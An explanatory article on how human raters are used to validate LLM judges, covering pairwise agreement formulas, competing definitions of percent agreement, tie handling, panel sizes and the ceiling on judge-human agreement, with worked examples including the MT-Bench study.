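# Pairwise agreement among human raters and the ceiling on judge-human agreement

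## How human raters are used to check a model judge

A model judge is a large language model that grades text in place of a human reader. The text is usually another model's output, such as a chat reply, a summary, or an answer that has to match the facts in a document. Human grading is slow and expensive, and comparing dozens of models on thousands of questions requires far more grades than people can supply. Developers therefore use a judge's labels to rank models, filter content, or search for harmful replies.

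*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the main ways a model can judge answers. In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it reads one answer and gives it a score. Where a correct solution exists, as for a maths problem, the judge can consult it while grading. Many judges give only a pass or a fail, which is a score with two values.

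A model judge's labels can depend on things that have nothing to do with quality. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases, and the two other models they tried did worse. Those models are long out of date, but the concern applies to model judges in general. A bias of this kind recurs from item to item, so grading more items does not remove it. The obvious check is to have people label some of the same material and see whether the judge's labels match theirs. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this step meta-evaluation in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*.

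### What a validation study looks like

Researchers start by drawing a sample of items. Each item is either a single answer to grade or a pair of answers to compare. Several human raters (also called annotators, labellers or coders) label each item. The judge labels the same items, and the researchers count how often the labels match.

*SciIntBench* (2026) tests whether models keep to the norms of research integrity under pressure from a user. To check the judges, the researchers sampled 1,000 model responses, 200 for each of the five ways they had framed their requests. Three raters labelled the responses with the same decision rubric as the judges, and the majority decision became the human label. Three responses were failed generations with nothing to grade, which left 997.

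The raters must work independently, because people who confer or see the judge's label first may agree for reasons unrelated to the item. In *Tiny Moves* (2026), a paper on refining scientific hypotheses, the raters never saw each other's labels or the model's. They worked from the exact prompt the model had received, so differences in instructions could not cause a mismatch.

How much to train raters beforehand is less settled. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, gave their raters worked examples and required 80% accuracy on a 350-task pilot before the real labelling began. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, labelled political texts themselves, alongside 13 models. They ruled out any discussion of hard cases because it could have given them shared readings that were not in the written instructions and that the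 models had no access to. Training probably raises agreement among raters, but it also makes them less like a person who has only the instructions.

By 2026, papers on other subjects routinely included a check of this kind in an appendix. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) needed judges for three decisions: whether a model's formula was scientifically valid, how much of a hidden equation it recovered, and whether a formula that a model wrote from memory matched the published one. For each decision they drew 135 items, 15 from each of nine models, and spread them across the judge's output levels so that its rarer verdicts were also tested. Five researchers with scientific training labelled every item from the same material the judge had seen, in shuffled order, without seeing the judge's label or the name of the model. Huang,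 Liu and colleagues took the majority vote of the five as the human label and compared the judge's agreement with it to the agreement between pairs of experts. They acknowledge that the judge's average over the whole benchmark could differ from these scores, because the sample was a deliberate mix of common and borderline cases.

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots encourage dependence and false intimacy. Its judge decided, yes or no, whether a reply broke a given rule. Six raters worked in three pairs, each pair labelling 30 replies, and the judge labelled all 90. A second round added 180 replies, 20 for each of nine rules. The judge gave more than 91,000 verdicts in total, so confidence in all of them depends on the few hundred that people also labelled.

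Researchers pay for several raters per item, even though five cost five times as much as one. With only one rater, they can measure how often the judge matches a person but can't tell whether that rate is good. A 75% match rate looks respectable for a machine if two careful people also agree on 75% of the items, but poor if they agree on 99%.

### Agreement in place of an answer key

Scoring a model judge against correct answers would be simpler than comparing it with human raters, but much of what judges grade, unlike a maths problem, has no correct answer. For example, one of the questions that Zheng and colleagues gave their chatbots asked for an engaging travel blog post about a trip to Hawaii. There is no reference answer for what the post should say, or for which of two posts is better.

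Guerdan and colleagues argue that qualities such as helpfulness, toxicity or relevance rarely have a single correct rating. Raters may disagree with each other, but a single rater may also find two labels defensible, because the text lacks context (an insult may be a joke between friends) or because the instructions don't define the quality closely enough. If the form allows only one label, the rater has to choose, and the data may then record "toxic" from someone who could as easily have chosen the other label. The standard practice is to merge several such ratings into one "gold" label and treat it as correct, which doesn't resolve the ambiguity.

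Researchers measure agreement as a proxy for correctness. Nakamura and colleagues point out that when a model's label differs from a human's, the model may be wrong, the human may be wrong, or the text and the labelling rule may permit both readings. Comparing the labels cannot show which explanation is right. A match is no easier to interpret, since both labels may be right or both may be wrong.

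A side test in *EUDAIMONIA* shows that raters may share the same error. Huang and colleagues, who knew the correct answers in this test, showed seven people pairs of chatbot queries, one typed by a real user and one rewritten by a model, and asked which was real. On rewrites that had passed an automatic filter for naturalness, the seven were right 29% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The group was small, but a score that far below chance suggests that they shared a mistaken idea of what a real query looks like.

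Suppose two people each pick the fake query instead of the real one 71% of the time, independently. They will agree in about 59% of cases (0.71 × 0.71 + 0.29 × 0.29), and roughly six out of seven of their shared answers will be wrong. A judge that always picked the real query would agree with each person 29% of the time, while one that always picked the fake would agree 71% of the time.

### Five items and three raters

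A small invented example shows what the terms mean. For each of five questions, three people and a model judge compare two answers, A and B.

| Item | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Majority label | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A | A |
| 2 | B | B | B | B | B |
| 3 | A | A | B | A | A |
| 4 | B | A | B | B | A |
| 5 | B | B | B | B | B |

The raters who labelled an item are its *panel*. Here one panel labelled every item, though in many studies different items have different panels. Items 3 and 4 are *split votes*, meaning the panel was not unanimous.

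The *majority label* is the label that most of the panel chose. Three raters choosing between two options always produce a majority. With an even number of raters or more than two options, there may be no majority, so researchers need a rule for settling the label. In their study of scientific laws, Huang and colleagues used the median label when there was no majority. In *Tiny Moves*, two people labelled each item, and an error counted as present only if both had flagged it.

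*Human-human agreement* is the chance that two different raters, drawn at random from an item's panel, gave the same label, averaged over the items. Each item has three raters and so three pairs, which gives 15 pairs across the table's five items. All nine pairs on the three unanimous items match, and each of the two split items adds one matching pair, so agreement is 11 out of 15, or 73%.

*Judge-human agreement* is the chance that the judge and a randomly chosen rater from the panel gave the same label, again averaged over the items. The table also has fifteen of these comparisons. Nine match on the unanimous items, two on item 3, and one on item 4, where the judge agreed with the lone dissenter, for a total of 12 out of 15, or 80%.

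The table doesn't record which answer was actually better. If A was the better answer on item 5, then three raters and the judge were all wrong, but both percentages would stay the same.

### Judges that agree with people more than people agree with each other

In this example the judge has a higher agreement rate than the humans, 80% to 73%, even though it went against the majority on one item in five. The same pattern appears in published studies. In the best-known case, Zheng and colleagues reported 85% agreement between GPT-4 and their human experts, against 81% among the experts. Han and colleagues had 54 judges score answers on 1,994 items that three experts had also scored. They classed four judges as "super-consistent" because these agreed with the experts more closely than the experts typically agreed with one another, after correcting for chance agreement. The researchers left open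 whether this reflects greater reliability or a tendency to oversimplify difficult cases.

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) used a model to label the steps in AI agents' reasoning, and three experts reviewed a sample of the labels. Here too, the experts agreed with the model more (95.7%) than with each other (92.6%). The comparison needs some caution because the experts reviewed the model's labels, marking most of them correct, instead of labelling the steps blind, and it is easier to accept a label than to arrive at the same one unaided.

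When a judge agrees with human raters more often than they agree with each other, it may be doing the job better than a person, but the two percentages cannot establish this because they come from different kinds of comparison. A human pair includes two people who can each make mistakes or interpret an item unusually, while a judge-human pair includes only one. If one rater on a panel of three disagrees with the other two, two of the three human pairs disagree. A judge that gave the majority label would disagree with only one of the three raters.

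The detailed figures from Ríos-García and colleagues illustrate this. When the task was to name the type of each reasoning step, one expert, who was stricter than the other two, agreed with the model on 92.8% of the labels. The other two each agreed with it on 99.3%, making the average 97.1%. Among the experts, the two pairs that included the stricter one agreed on 92.1% and 94.5%, and the remaining pair on 98.8%, an average of 95.1%. The experts' average was lower because the stricter expert was in two of the three human pairs but only one of the three comparisons with the model.

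A human rater could have the same advantage. If a fourth person had given the labels in the last column of the table, that person would also have scored 80% against a panel whose members agree with each other 73% of the time, while disagreeing with most of the panel on item 4.

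## Computing pairwise agreement, and what a split vote costs

The 73% agreement among the raters in the five-item example came from counting pairs by hand. A short formula does the same count for any number of raters and labels.

### The score for one item

With two raters, agreement is the share of items to which both gave the same label. With three, this definition doesn't cover items on which two raters agree and the third doesn't. The usual solution is to score each item by the proportion of its pairs of labels that match. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) traces this method to a 1971 paper by the statistician Joseph Fleiss.

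Suppose n raters label an item and nₖ of them choose label k. Each rater can be paired with n − 1 others, and this counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. By the same reasoning, the raters who chose label k form nₖ(nₖ − 1)/2 pairs among themselves. Those pairs match, and a pair that mixes two labels does not. Adding up the matching pairs for every label and dividing by the total number of pairs makes the halves cancel:

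agreement on the item = Σ nₖ(nₖ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Σ means the sum over the labels. In Artstein and Poesio's example, three people classify a line of dialogue. Two call it a statement and one calls it a request for information, so the score is (2 × 1 + 1 × 0) / (3 × 2), or 1/3.

The formula is also a probability, as Gwet (2015) points out in *On Krippendorff's Alpha Coefficient*. Draw one of the item's raters at random, and the chance that this person chose label k is nₖ/n. Of the n − 1 raters left, nₖ − 1 also chose k, so a second draw matches the first with probability (nₖ − 1)/(n − 1). Multiplying the two and summing over labels gives the same expression. Human-human agreement for a whole study is the average of these item scores. (Fleiss' kappa starts from the same average and then corrects it for chance.)

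| Raters | Votes | Matching pairs | Agreement on the item | Raters in the largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3–0 | 3 of 3 | 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 2–1 | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 3 | 1–1–1 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 33% |
| 4 | 3–1 | 3 of 6 | 0.5 | 75% |
| 4 | 2–2 | 2 of 6 | 0.33 | 50% |
| 4 | 2–1–1 | 1 of 6 | 0.17 | 50% |
| 5 | 4–1 | 6 of 10 | 0.6 | 80% |
| 5 | 3–2 | 4 of 10 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 5 | 3–1–1 | 3 of 10 | 0.3 | 60% |

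When three raters choose between two labels, at least two of them must agree, so the lowest possible pairwise agreement on an item is 1/3.

### One dissenter among three

When three raters split 2–1, two thirds of the panel agree on the label, but only one of the three pairs of raters does, so the item's pairwise agreement is 1/3 instead of the 1 it would get from a unanimous vote.

If one rater in a panel of n disagrees with the rest, who all agree, then n − 1 of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs disagree. That fraction is 2/n, twice the dissenter's share of the votes. It is two thirds with three raters, a half with four, two fifths with five and one fifth with ten. A judge that gives the majority label disagrees only with the dissenter, so on a 2–1 item it agrees with 2/3 of the raters, while only 1/3 of the human pairs agree.

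If three raters choose between two labels, every item is either unanimous, with pairwise agreement of 1, or split 2–1, with pairwise agreement of 1/3. If s is the share of split items, human-human agreement is (1 − s) + s/3 = 1 − 2s/3.

If 100 items get three votes each and 30 of them split 2–1, the 70 unanimous items supply 210 matching pairs and the 30 split items supply 30 more. Agreement is therefore 240 out of 300 pairs, or 80%, which matches the formula (1 − 2 × 0.3/3). Only 30 of the 300 votes went against a majority, so agreement is 20 percentage points below 100% even though only 10% of votes were in the minority.

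### Three figures called "percent agreement"

A researcher might also report two other figures for the same 100 items. The unanimity rate, the share of items on which all raters agreed, is 70%. The average majority share, the share of raters who voted with the majority on each item, averaged over items, is 90%. Papers use "percent agreement" or "percentage agreement" for both of these figures and for pairwise agreement.

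*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) defines percentage agreement as the number of agreed items divided by the total number of items. With more than two raters, this most naturally means the share of items on which all raters agree. The paper gives the pairwise formula separately, under Fleiss' kappa. Gwet uses "percent agreement" for the pairwise average. *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses "percentage agreement" for the majority share, so an item on which three of five raters agree scores 60%. The pairwise score for that item is 40% if the other two raters agree with each other and 30% if they don't.

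This confusion predates model judges. In *Assessing agreement on classification tasks* (1996), Carletta compared how dialogue researchers had measured reliability. One group counted matches over all pairs of coders, while another reported "percent agreement" with the majority opinion among seven coders. Carletta objected that with two categories, the majority version guarantees at least 50%, however badly the coders do. With three raters, the minimum is 67%. Three people tossing coins would average a unanimity rate of 25%, pairwise agreement of 50% and a majority share of 75%.

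When three raters choose between two labels, a reader can't tell from "80% agreement" alone how many items they disagreed on. The raters split on 20% of the items if 80% is the unanimity rate, 30% if it is the average pairwise agreement, and 60% if it is the average share of raters in the majority.

The gap is just as wide in real data. The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus consists of sentence pairs whose second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, collected five labels for each of about 57,000 pairs. All five matched on 58.3% of the pairs, while 89.0% of the individual labels matched the majority label. They did not report pairwise agreement, but we can calculate it from their Fleiss' kappa of 0.70. The three labels were almost equally common,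 so chance agreement was about one third, and pairwise agreement was about 80% (0.70 of the way from one third to 1). Agreement on the same labels is therefore 58%, 80% or 89%, depending on the measure. Elangovan and colleagues reanalysed 10,000 items from this corpus and list the humans' percentage agreement as 88%, but pairwise agreement was about 79%, judging by the chance-corrected scores they list beside it.

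Some papers state which figure they mean. *Cannot or Should Not?*, a 2024 study of how models refuse requests, calls its measure the "average share of majority label among labels". Kaplan, in *In the Loop*, a video series from a company that makes labelling software, calls the majority share "aggregate agreement" and contrasts it with pairwise agreement. In Kaplan's example, four raters pick the best of three answers and split 2–1–1, which gives 50% aggregate agreement and 17% pairwise agreement. A 2–2 split would also give 50% aggregate agreement, since the majority share depends only on the largest group. Pairwise agreement would double to 33%, because the other two raters would now agree with each other.

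With three raters and two labels, any one of the three figures determines the other two, but with more labels it only limits them. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), three raters scored a student-policy chatbot's answers from 0 to 2 for how well the source documents supported them. They were unanimous on 35 of the 39 items (89.7%). If the other four items all split 2–1, pairwise agreement was 93.2%. If the raters gave three different scores on all four, it was 89.7%.

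*Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports pairwise agreement instead. Three annotators rated the stance of 200 texts, and exact agreement averaged 54.5% over the three pairs of annotators. The unanimity rate could be anywhere from 32%, if all the remaining texts split 2–1, to 54.5%, if all the remaining texts received three different ratings. The 54.5% is not directly comparable with the 89.7% from *Unjamming Deferrals* because they measure different quantities.

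Unanimity also gets harder to reach as panels grow. Suppose that on every item each rater independently has a 90% chance of choosing one label and a 10% chance of choosing the other. Two raters will be unanimous on 82% of items, three on 73% and five on 59%, although the raters are equally consistent. Expected pairwise agreement is 82% for all three panel sizes, so it is the better figure for comparing studies. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five annotators labelled each turn of a conversation and were unanimous on only about 25% of the items. Any three of those annotators would have been unanimous at least as often. The researchers sorted the remaining items by the most votes any label received, calling two of five a "plurality" and three or four of five a "majority". Pairwise agreement in the "majority" group ranges from 0.3 for a 3–1–1 vote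 to 0.6 for a 4–1 vote.

### Panels of different sizes

Averaging the item scores gives the same result as pooling all the pairs and counting matches when every item has the same number of raters. If panels differ in size, the two methods can give very different results, because pooling gives larger panels more weight.

Suppose two raters agree on item 1 and five raters split 3–2 on item 2. Item 1 has one pair of raters, which matches, and item 2 has ten pairs, of which four match. Averaging the two items' agreement rates, 100% and 40%, gives 70%. Pooling the pairs gives 5 matches out of 11, or 45%, because item 2 contributes ten times as many pairs as item 1.

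*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives a less extreme case. Four observers sort twelve items into five categories, with seven of the 48 possible labels missing. Gwet, using the same data, averages the item scores and gets 81.8%. Krippendorff weights each item by its number of labels and gets 32 matches out of 40, or 80%. Pooling all the pairs gives 43 out of 55, or 78.2%. Averaging over the six pairs of observers gives 77.8%. Artstein and Poesio note that this last method matches averaging over items when everyone labels everything, but the two differ here because some labels are missing.

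Weighting the average agreement rate by the number of shared labels often makes little difference. In the study of AI agents' reasoning by Ríos-García and colleagues, one pair of experts shared 542 labels and agreed on 92.1%, while another pair shared 416 and agreed on 94.5%. The plain average is 93.3%, and the weighted average is 93.1%.

Agreement figures are most likely to mislead when the size of the panel depends on how hard the item is. Some researchers save money by having two people label everything and adding a third only when they disagree. Say the first two agree on 80 of 100 items, with two labels to choose from. On each of the other 20 items, the third rater must match one of the first two, which raises the item's score from 0 to 1/3. The average over items rises from 80% to 86.7%, though the raters are no more consistent. Pooling all the pairs instead lowers the figure to 71.4%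 (100 matches out of 140 pairs), because each disputed item now has three pairs and each of the others still has one. The sensible figure is the original 80%, computed from the first two labels alone. If panels differ in size for reasons unrelated to the items, such as a rater falling ill, both methods estimate the same quantity, and averaging over items gives each item equal weight.

An item with a single rater has no pairs, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Krippendorff and Gwet both leave such items out. One of the twelve items in their shared example has only one label. A script could mistakenly score it as full agreement because no labels differ, which would raise Gwet's 81.8% to 83.3%. Scoring it as zero would lower the figure to 75%. Elangovan and colleagues set a stricter minimum of three votes per item when they used human votes on pairs of chatbot answers, where the number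 of votes varied.

### Tie votes and near misses

Raters who compare two answers can often declare a tie, so researchers have to decide whether to treat a tie like any other label. *MindTailor* (2026), a paper on an emotional support system, reports agreement among its model judges both ways. "Exact" agreement counts a tie as a third label, while "directional" agreement excludes any item that either judge in the pair called a tie. The three pairs of judges had exact agreement of 66%, 71% and 76%, and directional agreement of 82%, 86% and 91%.

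The best-known study of model judges also excludes ties from its figure of 81% agreement among human experts, which GPT-4 exceeded. With ties included, *MindTailor* notes, the experts agreed with each other about 63% of the time.

Dropping ties can drastically change the score on a single item. If three raters vote A, A and tie, exact agreement is 1/3, but dropping the tie leaves two matching votes and a score of 1. If they vote A, tie and tie, exact agreement is again 1/3, but dropping the ties leaves only one vote, so the item drops out of the calculation. Items that raters find hard to judge are the most likely to drop out. Agreement computed without ties therefore covers only votes that expressed a preference, and it should be compared only with a judge's score computed in the same way.

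Rating scales raise a similar problem, because exact agreement counts a 4 and a 5 as a mismatch, just as it does a 1 and a 5. In *Framing the Narrative*, annotators gave exactly the same rating 54.5% of the time and were within one point of each other 90.6% of the time. Both figures describe the ratings fairly, but the second treats a one-point difference as agreement.

### Fixed raters and a changing pool

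The pairwise formula uses only the number of votes for each label, not who cast them. It therefore works equally well whether the same three people label everything or each item goes to whoever is available, but the resulting percentages need to be interpreted differently in the two cases.

With a fixed panel, one unusual rater affects every item. In Krippendorff's twelve-item example, observer C is the only one who disagrees on both items that split 3–1. Leaving C out raises average agreement from 82% to 90%. Because the observers rated most of the same items, anyone with the full table can trace the disagreement to C.

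Low agreement is harder to interpret when the raters change between batches. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang and colleagues gave each batch of 30 replies its own pair of raters and report pooled agreement of 88.9%, or 80 matches out of 90. Averaging the three pairs' agreement rates would give the same result because the batches are equal in size. But no rater was compared with more than one other person, so if one pair had agreed less often, it would have been impossible to tell from the data whether a rater was too strict or the batch was hard.

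A pool of raters may also mix people who did different jobs. For each item in the Stanford corpus, four of the five labels came from workers who read the finished sentence pair, most of them from a group of about 30 trusted people. The fifth label was given in advance to the person who wrote the second sentence, who was asked to write a sentence that fit it. This label records what the sentence was meant to convey, but the formula counts it as another reader's opinion.

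The precision of the percentage also depends on whether it is meant to describe only these raters or a wider group. Gwet explains that if only these raters matter, the uncertainty comes from the choice of items. If they are a sample of the people who might have done the work, the choice of raters adds further uncertainty. In the twelve-item example, treating the raters as fixed gives a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 100% around 81.8%, and treating them as a sample gives 48% to 100%. A claim that a judge agrees with people as well as people agree with each other is usually about people in general, so it needs the wider interval.

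## The highest score a judge can reach against the same raters

A judge gives each item one label, and researchers compare that label with every rater's. If nₖ of an item's n raters chose the same label as the judge, judge-human agreement on the item is nₖ/n. No judge can do better than to give the most popular label, so there is a limit:

best score on the item = (largest nₖ) / n

The ceiling, the highest agreement any judge could reach with those raters, is the average of these limits over all items, which equals the average majority share. In the Stanford corpus that share was 89%, so even a judge that always gave the majority label would agree with those raters only 89% of the time.

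When three raters choose between two labels and split 2–1, a judge that sides with the majority gets the best possible score, 2/3. A judge that sides with the dissenter scores 1/3, the same as the humans. On a unanimous item the humans score 1, so the judge can only match them or score lower. The judge can therefore outscore the raters overall only if it gains more on the split items than it loses on the unanimous ones.

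In the five-item example, the highest possible score is 13 matches out of 15, or 87%. A judge can get nine matches on the three unanimous items and two on each of the two split items. The judge in the example got 12 because it matched only one rater on item 4.

### Why the majority label is the best answer

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, prove a closely related result. Their test leaves out one rater at a time and scores both that rater and the judge against the remaining raters. They show that a judge that always gives the full panel's majority label never scores below the rater left out. If that rater chose the majority label, the two scores are equal. If the rater chose another label, that label had at most as many votes as the majority label and loses one when the rater is left out, so the judge scores higher.

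When three raters vote A, A and B, a judge that says A has an advantage only in the round that leaves out the dissenter. In that round, the judge matches both remaining raters and the dissenter matches neither. In each of the other two rounds, the judge and the omitted A voter each match one of the two remaining raters. Averaged over the three rounds, the judge scores 2/3 and the humans 1/3, the same figures as before.

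*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) states the limit in terms of error. If p(y) is the chance that a person drawn at random from the whole population of raters gives an item label y, no model's error rate on that item can be lower than 1 minus the largest p(y). Researchers don't know these probabilities and have only a few votes per item. A ceiling computed from a small panel is exact for the votes collected, but tends to be too high as an estimate for people in general.

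Inoshita also points out that a ceiling means little until researchers have chosen a scoring rule. If they score the judge against the majority label instead of against individual raters, the ceiling is 100%, because a judge can match every majority. With numerical ratings, the best answer can also depend on the scoring rule. Suppose three raters give a summary 1, 5 and 5. To get the most exact matches, a judge should answer 5, but Calderon and colleagues show that under squared error the best answer is the mean, which here is 3.67.

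A judge that reproduced the variety of human opinion would score below the ceiling. Suppose two of three raters chose A and the third chose B, and the judge says A two thirds of the time and B one third of the time. Its expected score is 5/9 (2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3), compared with 6/9 for a judge that always says A. Exact agreement with individual raters is highest when the judge always gives the majority answer.

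### Getting the ceiling from human-human agreement

With three raters and two labels, a reader can work out the ceiling without seeing the votes. If s is the share of split items, the best possible score is 1 on the unanimous items and 2/3 on the others:

ceiling = (1 − s) + 2s/3 = 1 − s/3

Human-human agreement is 1 − 2s/3, so it falls below 100% by exactly twice as much as the ceiling does. This gives a simple identity:

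ceiling = (1 + human-human agreement) / 2

The ceiling is halfway between human-human agreement and 100%. In the earlier example with 30 split items out of 100, human-human agreement was 80%, so the ceiling is 90%.

The identity also holds for two raters, however many labels they can choose from. The judge can match both raters when they agree and at most one when they disagree, for a score of 1/2. If two raters agree on 80% of items, the ceiling is 80% plus half of the remaining 20%, which is again 90%.

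For larger panels or more labels, (1 + human-human agreement)/2 is still an upper limit, but the true ceiling may be lower. Suppose we draw two of an item's raters at random and compare the judge with both. The judge can match both if they gave the same label, but at most one if they gave different labels. Its average agreement therefore can't exceed the share of pairs that agree plus half the share that disagree, which equals the formula above. The judge reaches that limit only if it matches both raters in every pair that agrees and one rater in every pair that disagrees.

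When three raters give three different labels (a 1–1–1 split), the judge can't match at least one rater in every pair. It can agree with only one rater, so it matches neither of the other two. Its best score is 1/3, though the formula gives 1/2. A 2–2 split has a similar problem, because whichever label the judge picks, it misses both raters who chose the other one.

| Raters | Votes | Human-human agreement | Best judge score | (1 + human-human agreement)/2 |
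|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1–1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2–1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1–1–1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 3–1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 2–2 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 4–1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 3–2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The formula is exact when every panel is unanimous or has a single dissenter. It becomes less accurate as panels grow, because larger minorities become possible. If 30% of a very large panel chooses the less popular label on every item, human-human agreement is 58%, and the formula gives a ceiling of 79% when the actual ceiling is 70%.

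When raters have three or more labels to choose from, the published agreement rate may be consistent with a range of ceilings for a judge. In *Framing the Narrative*, pairwise agreement was 54.5%. If every text on which the three annotators differed split 2–1, the ceiling was 77%. If every such text received three different ratings, it was 70%. A judge's score of 72% would be well short of the maximum in the first case and impossible in the second.

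### The MT-Bench study

Zheng and colleagues described this asymmetry in 2023, in an appendix to the study that made model judges popular. The figures in that appendix make the study's main result easier to interpret: GPT-4 agreed with experts 85% of the time, and experts agreed with each other 81% of the time.

MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and coding. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and the follow-up asks the model to rewrite the post so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Zheng and colleagues collected answers from six models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B. Six models make 15 pairs, so the 80 questions gave 1,200 possible comparisons for each of the two turns.

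The human raters were 58 people, mostly graduate students, whom the researchers counted as experts. Each judged at least 20 randomly chosen questions, for $20 per 20 questions. They saw two anonymous answers and picked the better one or declared a tie, though the researchers asked them to use ties sparingly. They could skip up to five questions if they felt unsure, and they could look at a reference solution for some maths and reasoning questions. They cast about 3,000 votes. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023), in which the research group announced the public version of the data, gives the total as 3,300.

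GPT-4 judged every pair of answers twice, with the order swapped the second time. The researchers recorded a win only if GPT-4 preferred the same answer both times, and a tie if its two verdicts conflicted. They also had GPT-4 score each answer separately, then converted the scores into preferences.

Zheng and colleagues define agreement as the probability that two different individuals, selected at random, agree on a randomly selected question. The pair can be two humans or a judge and a human. They computed every figure twice, once counting ties as a third label and once excluding them. Random guessing would give 33% agreement in the first case and 50% in the second.

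| Comparison | With ties, first turn | With ties, second turn | Without ties, first turn | Without ties, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human with human | 63% | 67% | 81% | 82% |
| GPT-4 with human | 66% | 66% | 85% | 85% |
| GPT-4 with human majority | 67% | 68% | 85% | 85% |
| Human with human majority | 81% | 83% | 90% | 91% |

The familiar 85% and 81% come from the first turn without ties. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with humans 66% of the time on the first turn, compared with 63% between humans, and 66% on the second, compared with 67%. The abstract's claim that GPT-4 reached the same level of agreement as humans fits all four columns better than a claim that it beat them. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), a summary of the study for a wider audience, also calls GPT-4's agreement comparable to that between two human judges.

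The study also tested judges on 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors talk to two anonymous models and choose the better one. GPT-4 agreed with 87% of the votes when the researchers left out ties and 64% when they included them. Only the visitor who had the conversation voted on it, so the researchers report no human-human agreement for this part, and neither the human baseline nor a useful ceiling can be calculated.

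### GPT-4 and the ceiling

In their appendix, Zheng and colleagues use the same example of three people who vote A, A and B. They warn that agreement among humans could be a "lower estimation" compared with agreement between GPT-4 and humans.

To deal with this, they add a judge called "human-majority", which picks the label most of the humans gave. If a question has no majority, they split the credit evenly, so a vote for A on a question with equal numbers of A and B votes earns 1/2. They state that human-majority's agreement with individual humans is the upper bound on GPT-4's agreement with humans. This ceiling, computed from the human votes, was 90% on the first turn without ties and 81% with them.

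GPT-4's 85% was slightly less than halfway from the human-human figure of 81% to the ceiling of 90%. With ties included, it was three points above human-human agreement and 15 points below the ceiling. In both cases, most of the distance between human-human agreement and the ceiling remained, so GPT-4 still had room to improve even though it agreed with humans more often than they agreed with each other.

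The published ceilings fit the identity. Human-human agreement of 81% gives a ceiling of 90.5%, and 63% gives 81.5%, each within rounding of the reported figure. The second turn fits equally well, with 82% giving 91% and 67% giving 83.5%. This shows only that the figures are consistent with each other, since they all come from the same votes. Including ties adds a third label, so a panel of three or more raters can split three ways, but the identity holds for panels of two with any number of labels. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that 599 of the 761 comparisons with at least two human ratings had exactly two, so the identity still applies to most of them.

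More recent judges also score between human-human agreement and the ceiling. *ReFigBench* (2026) tests how well models rebuild scientific figures as editable PowerPoint slides. Its judge agreed with 72.4% of the human votes that expressed a preference, 13 points above the 59.1% agreement between people who compared the same two submissions. If the comparisons that several people judged were typical of the rest, the ceiling was at most about 80%, which puts the judge up to seven points below it.

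### Did GPT-4 follow the majority?

In the main text of the MT-Bench study, Zheng and colleagues take the 85% to mean that GPT-4's judgments "closely align with the majority of humans". Their appendix allows a direct test, because it also reports GPT-4's agreement with the majority label, which is 85% too.

A judge that usually followed the majority should do better against the majority label than against individuals. Take panels of three raters with two labels, where s is again the share of split items, and let b be the share of those split items on which the judge sides with the majority. The unanimous items contribute equally to both scores. On a split item, siding with the majority earns 1 against the majority label but only 2/3 against individuals, while siding with the dissenter earns 0 and 1/3. The difference between the two scores is therefore:

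agreement with the majority − agreement with individuals = s(2b − 1)/3

If raters split on 30% of items and the judge sides with the majority on 80% of those, it will score six percentage points higher against the majority than against individual raters on average. If the two scores are equal, the judge sided with the majority on only half of the split items, the rate expected by chance.

The panels were too small for the identical scores of 85% to show that GPT-4 did no better than chance on contested items. If only one person rated an item, that person's label is the majority label. If two people disagree, GPT-4 matches one of them and scores 1/2 against individuals, and the rule for questions without a majority also gives it 1/2 against the majority label. In both cases the two scores are equal whatever GPT-4 does. They can differ only when three or more people rated an item, and Haldar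 and Hockenmaier count only 162 such comparisons among the 2,400 in the data.

The first-turn counts with ties included show the same pattern. GPT-4's score against individuals covers 1,343 votes, and its score against the majority covers 821 items, or about 1.6 votes per item, so at least 299 items had only one vote. The study therefore gives no good evidence on whether GPT-4 followed the majority on contested items.

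Studies with larger panels do find that judges agree more with the majority label than with individual raters. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four annotators labelled 168 images that a judge had also scored. The judge's kappa, an agreement score that corrects for chance, was between 0.53 and 0.58 against each annotator and 0.73 against their majority. No two annotators agreed with each other as closely as the judge agreed with the majority. When Nakamura and colleagues replaced individual coders' labels with the majority label of three coders, agreement between models and humans rose by an average of 0.08 on Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected score.

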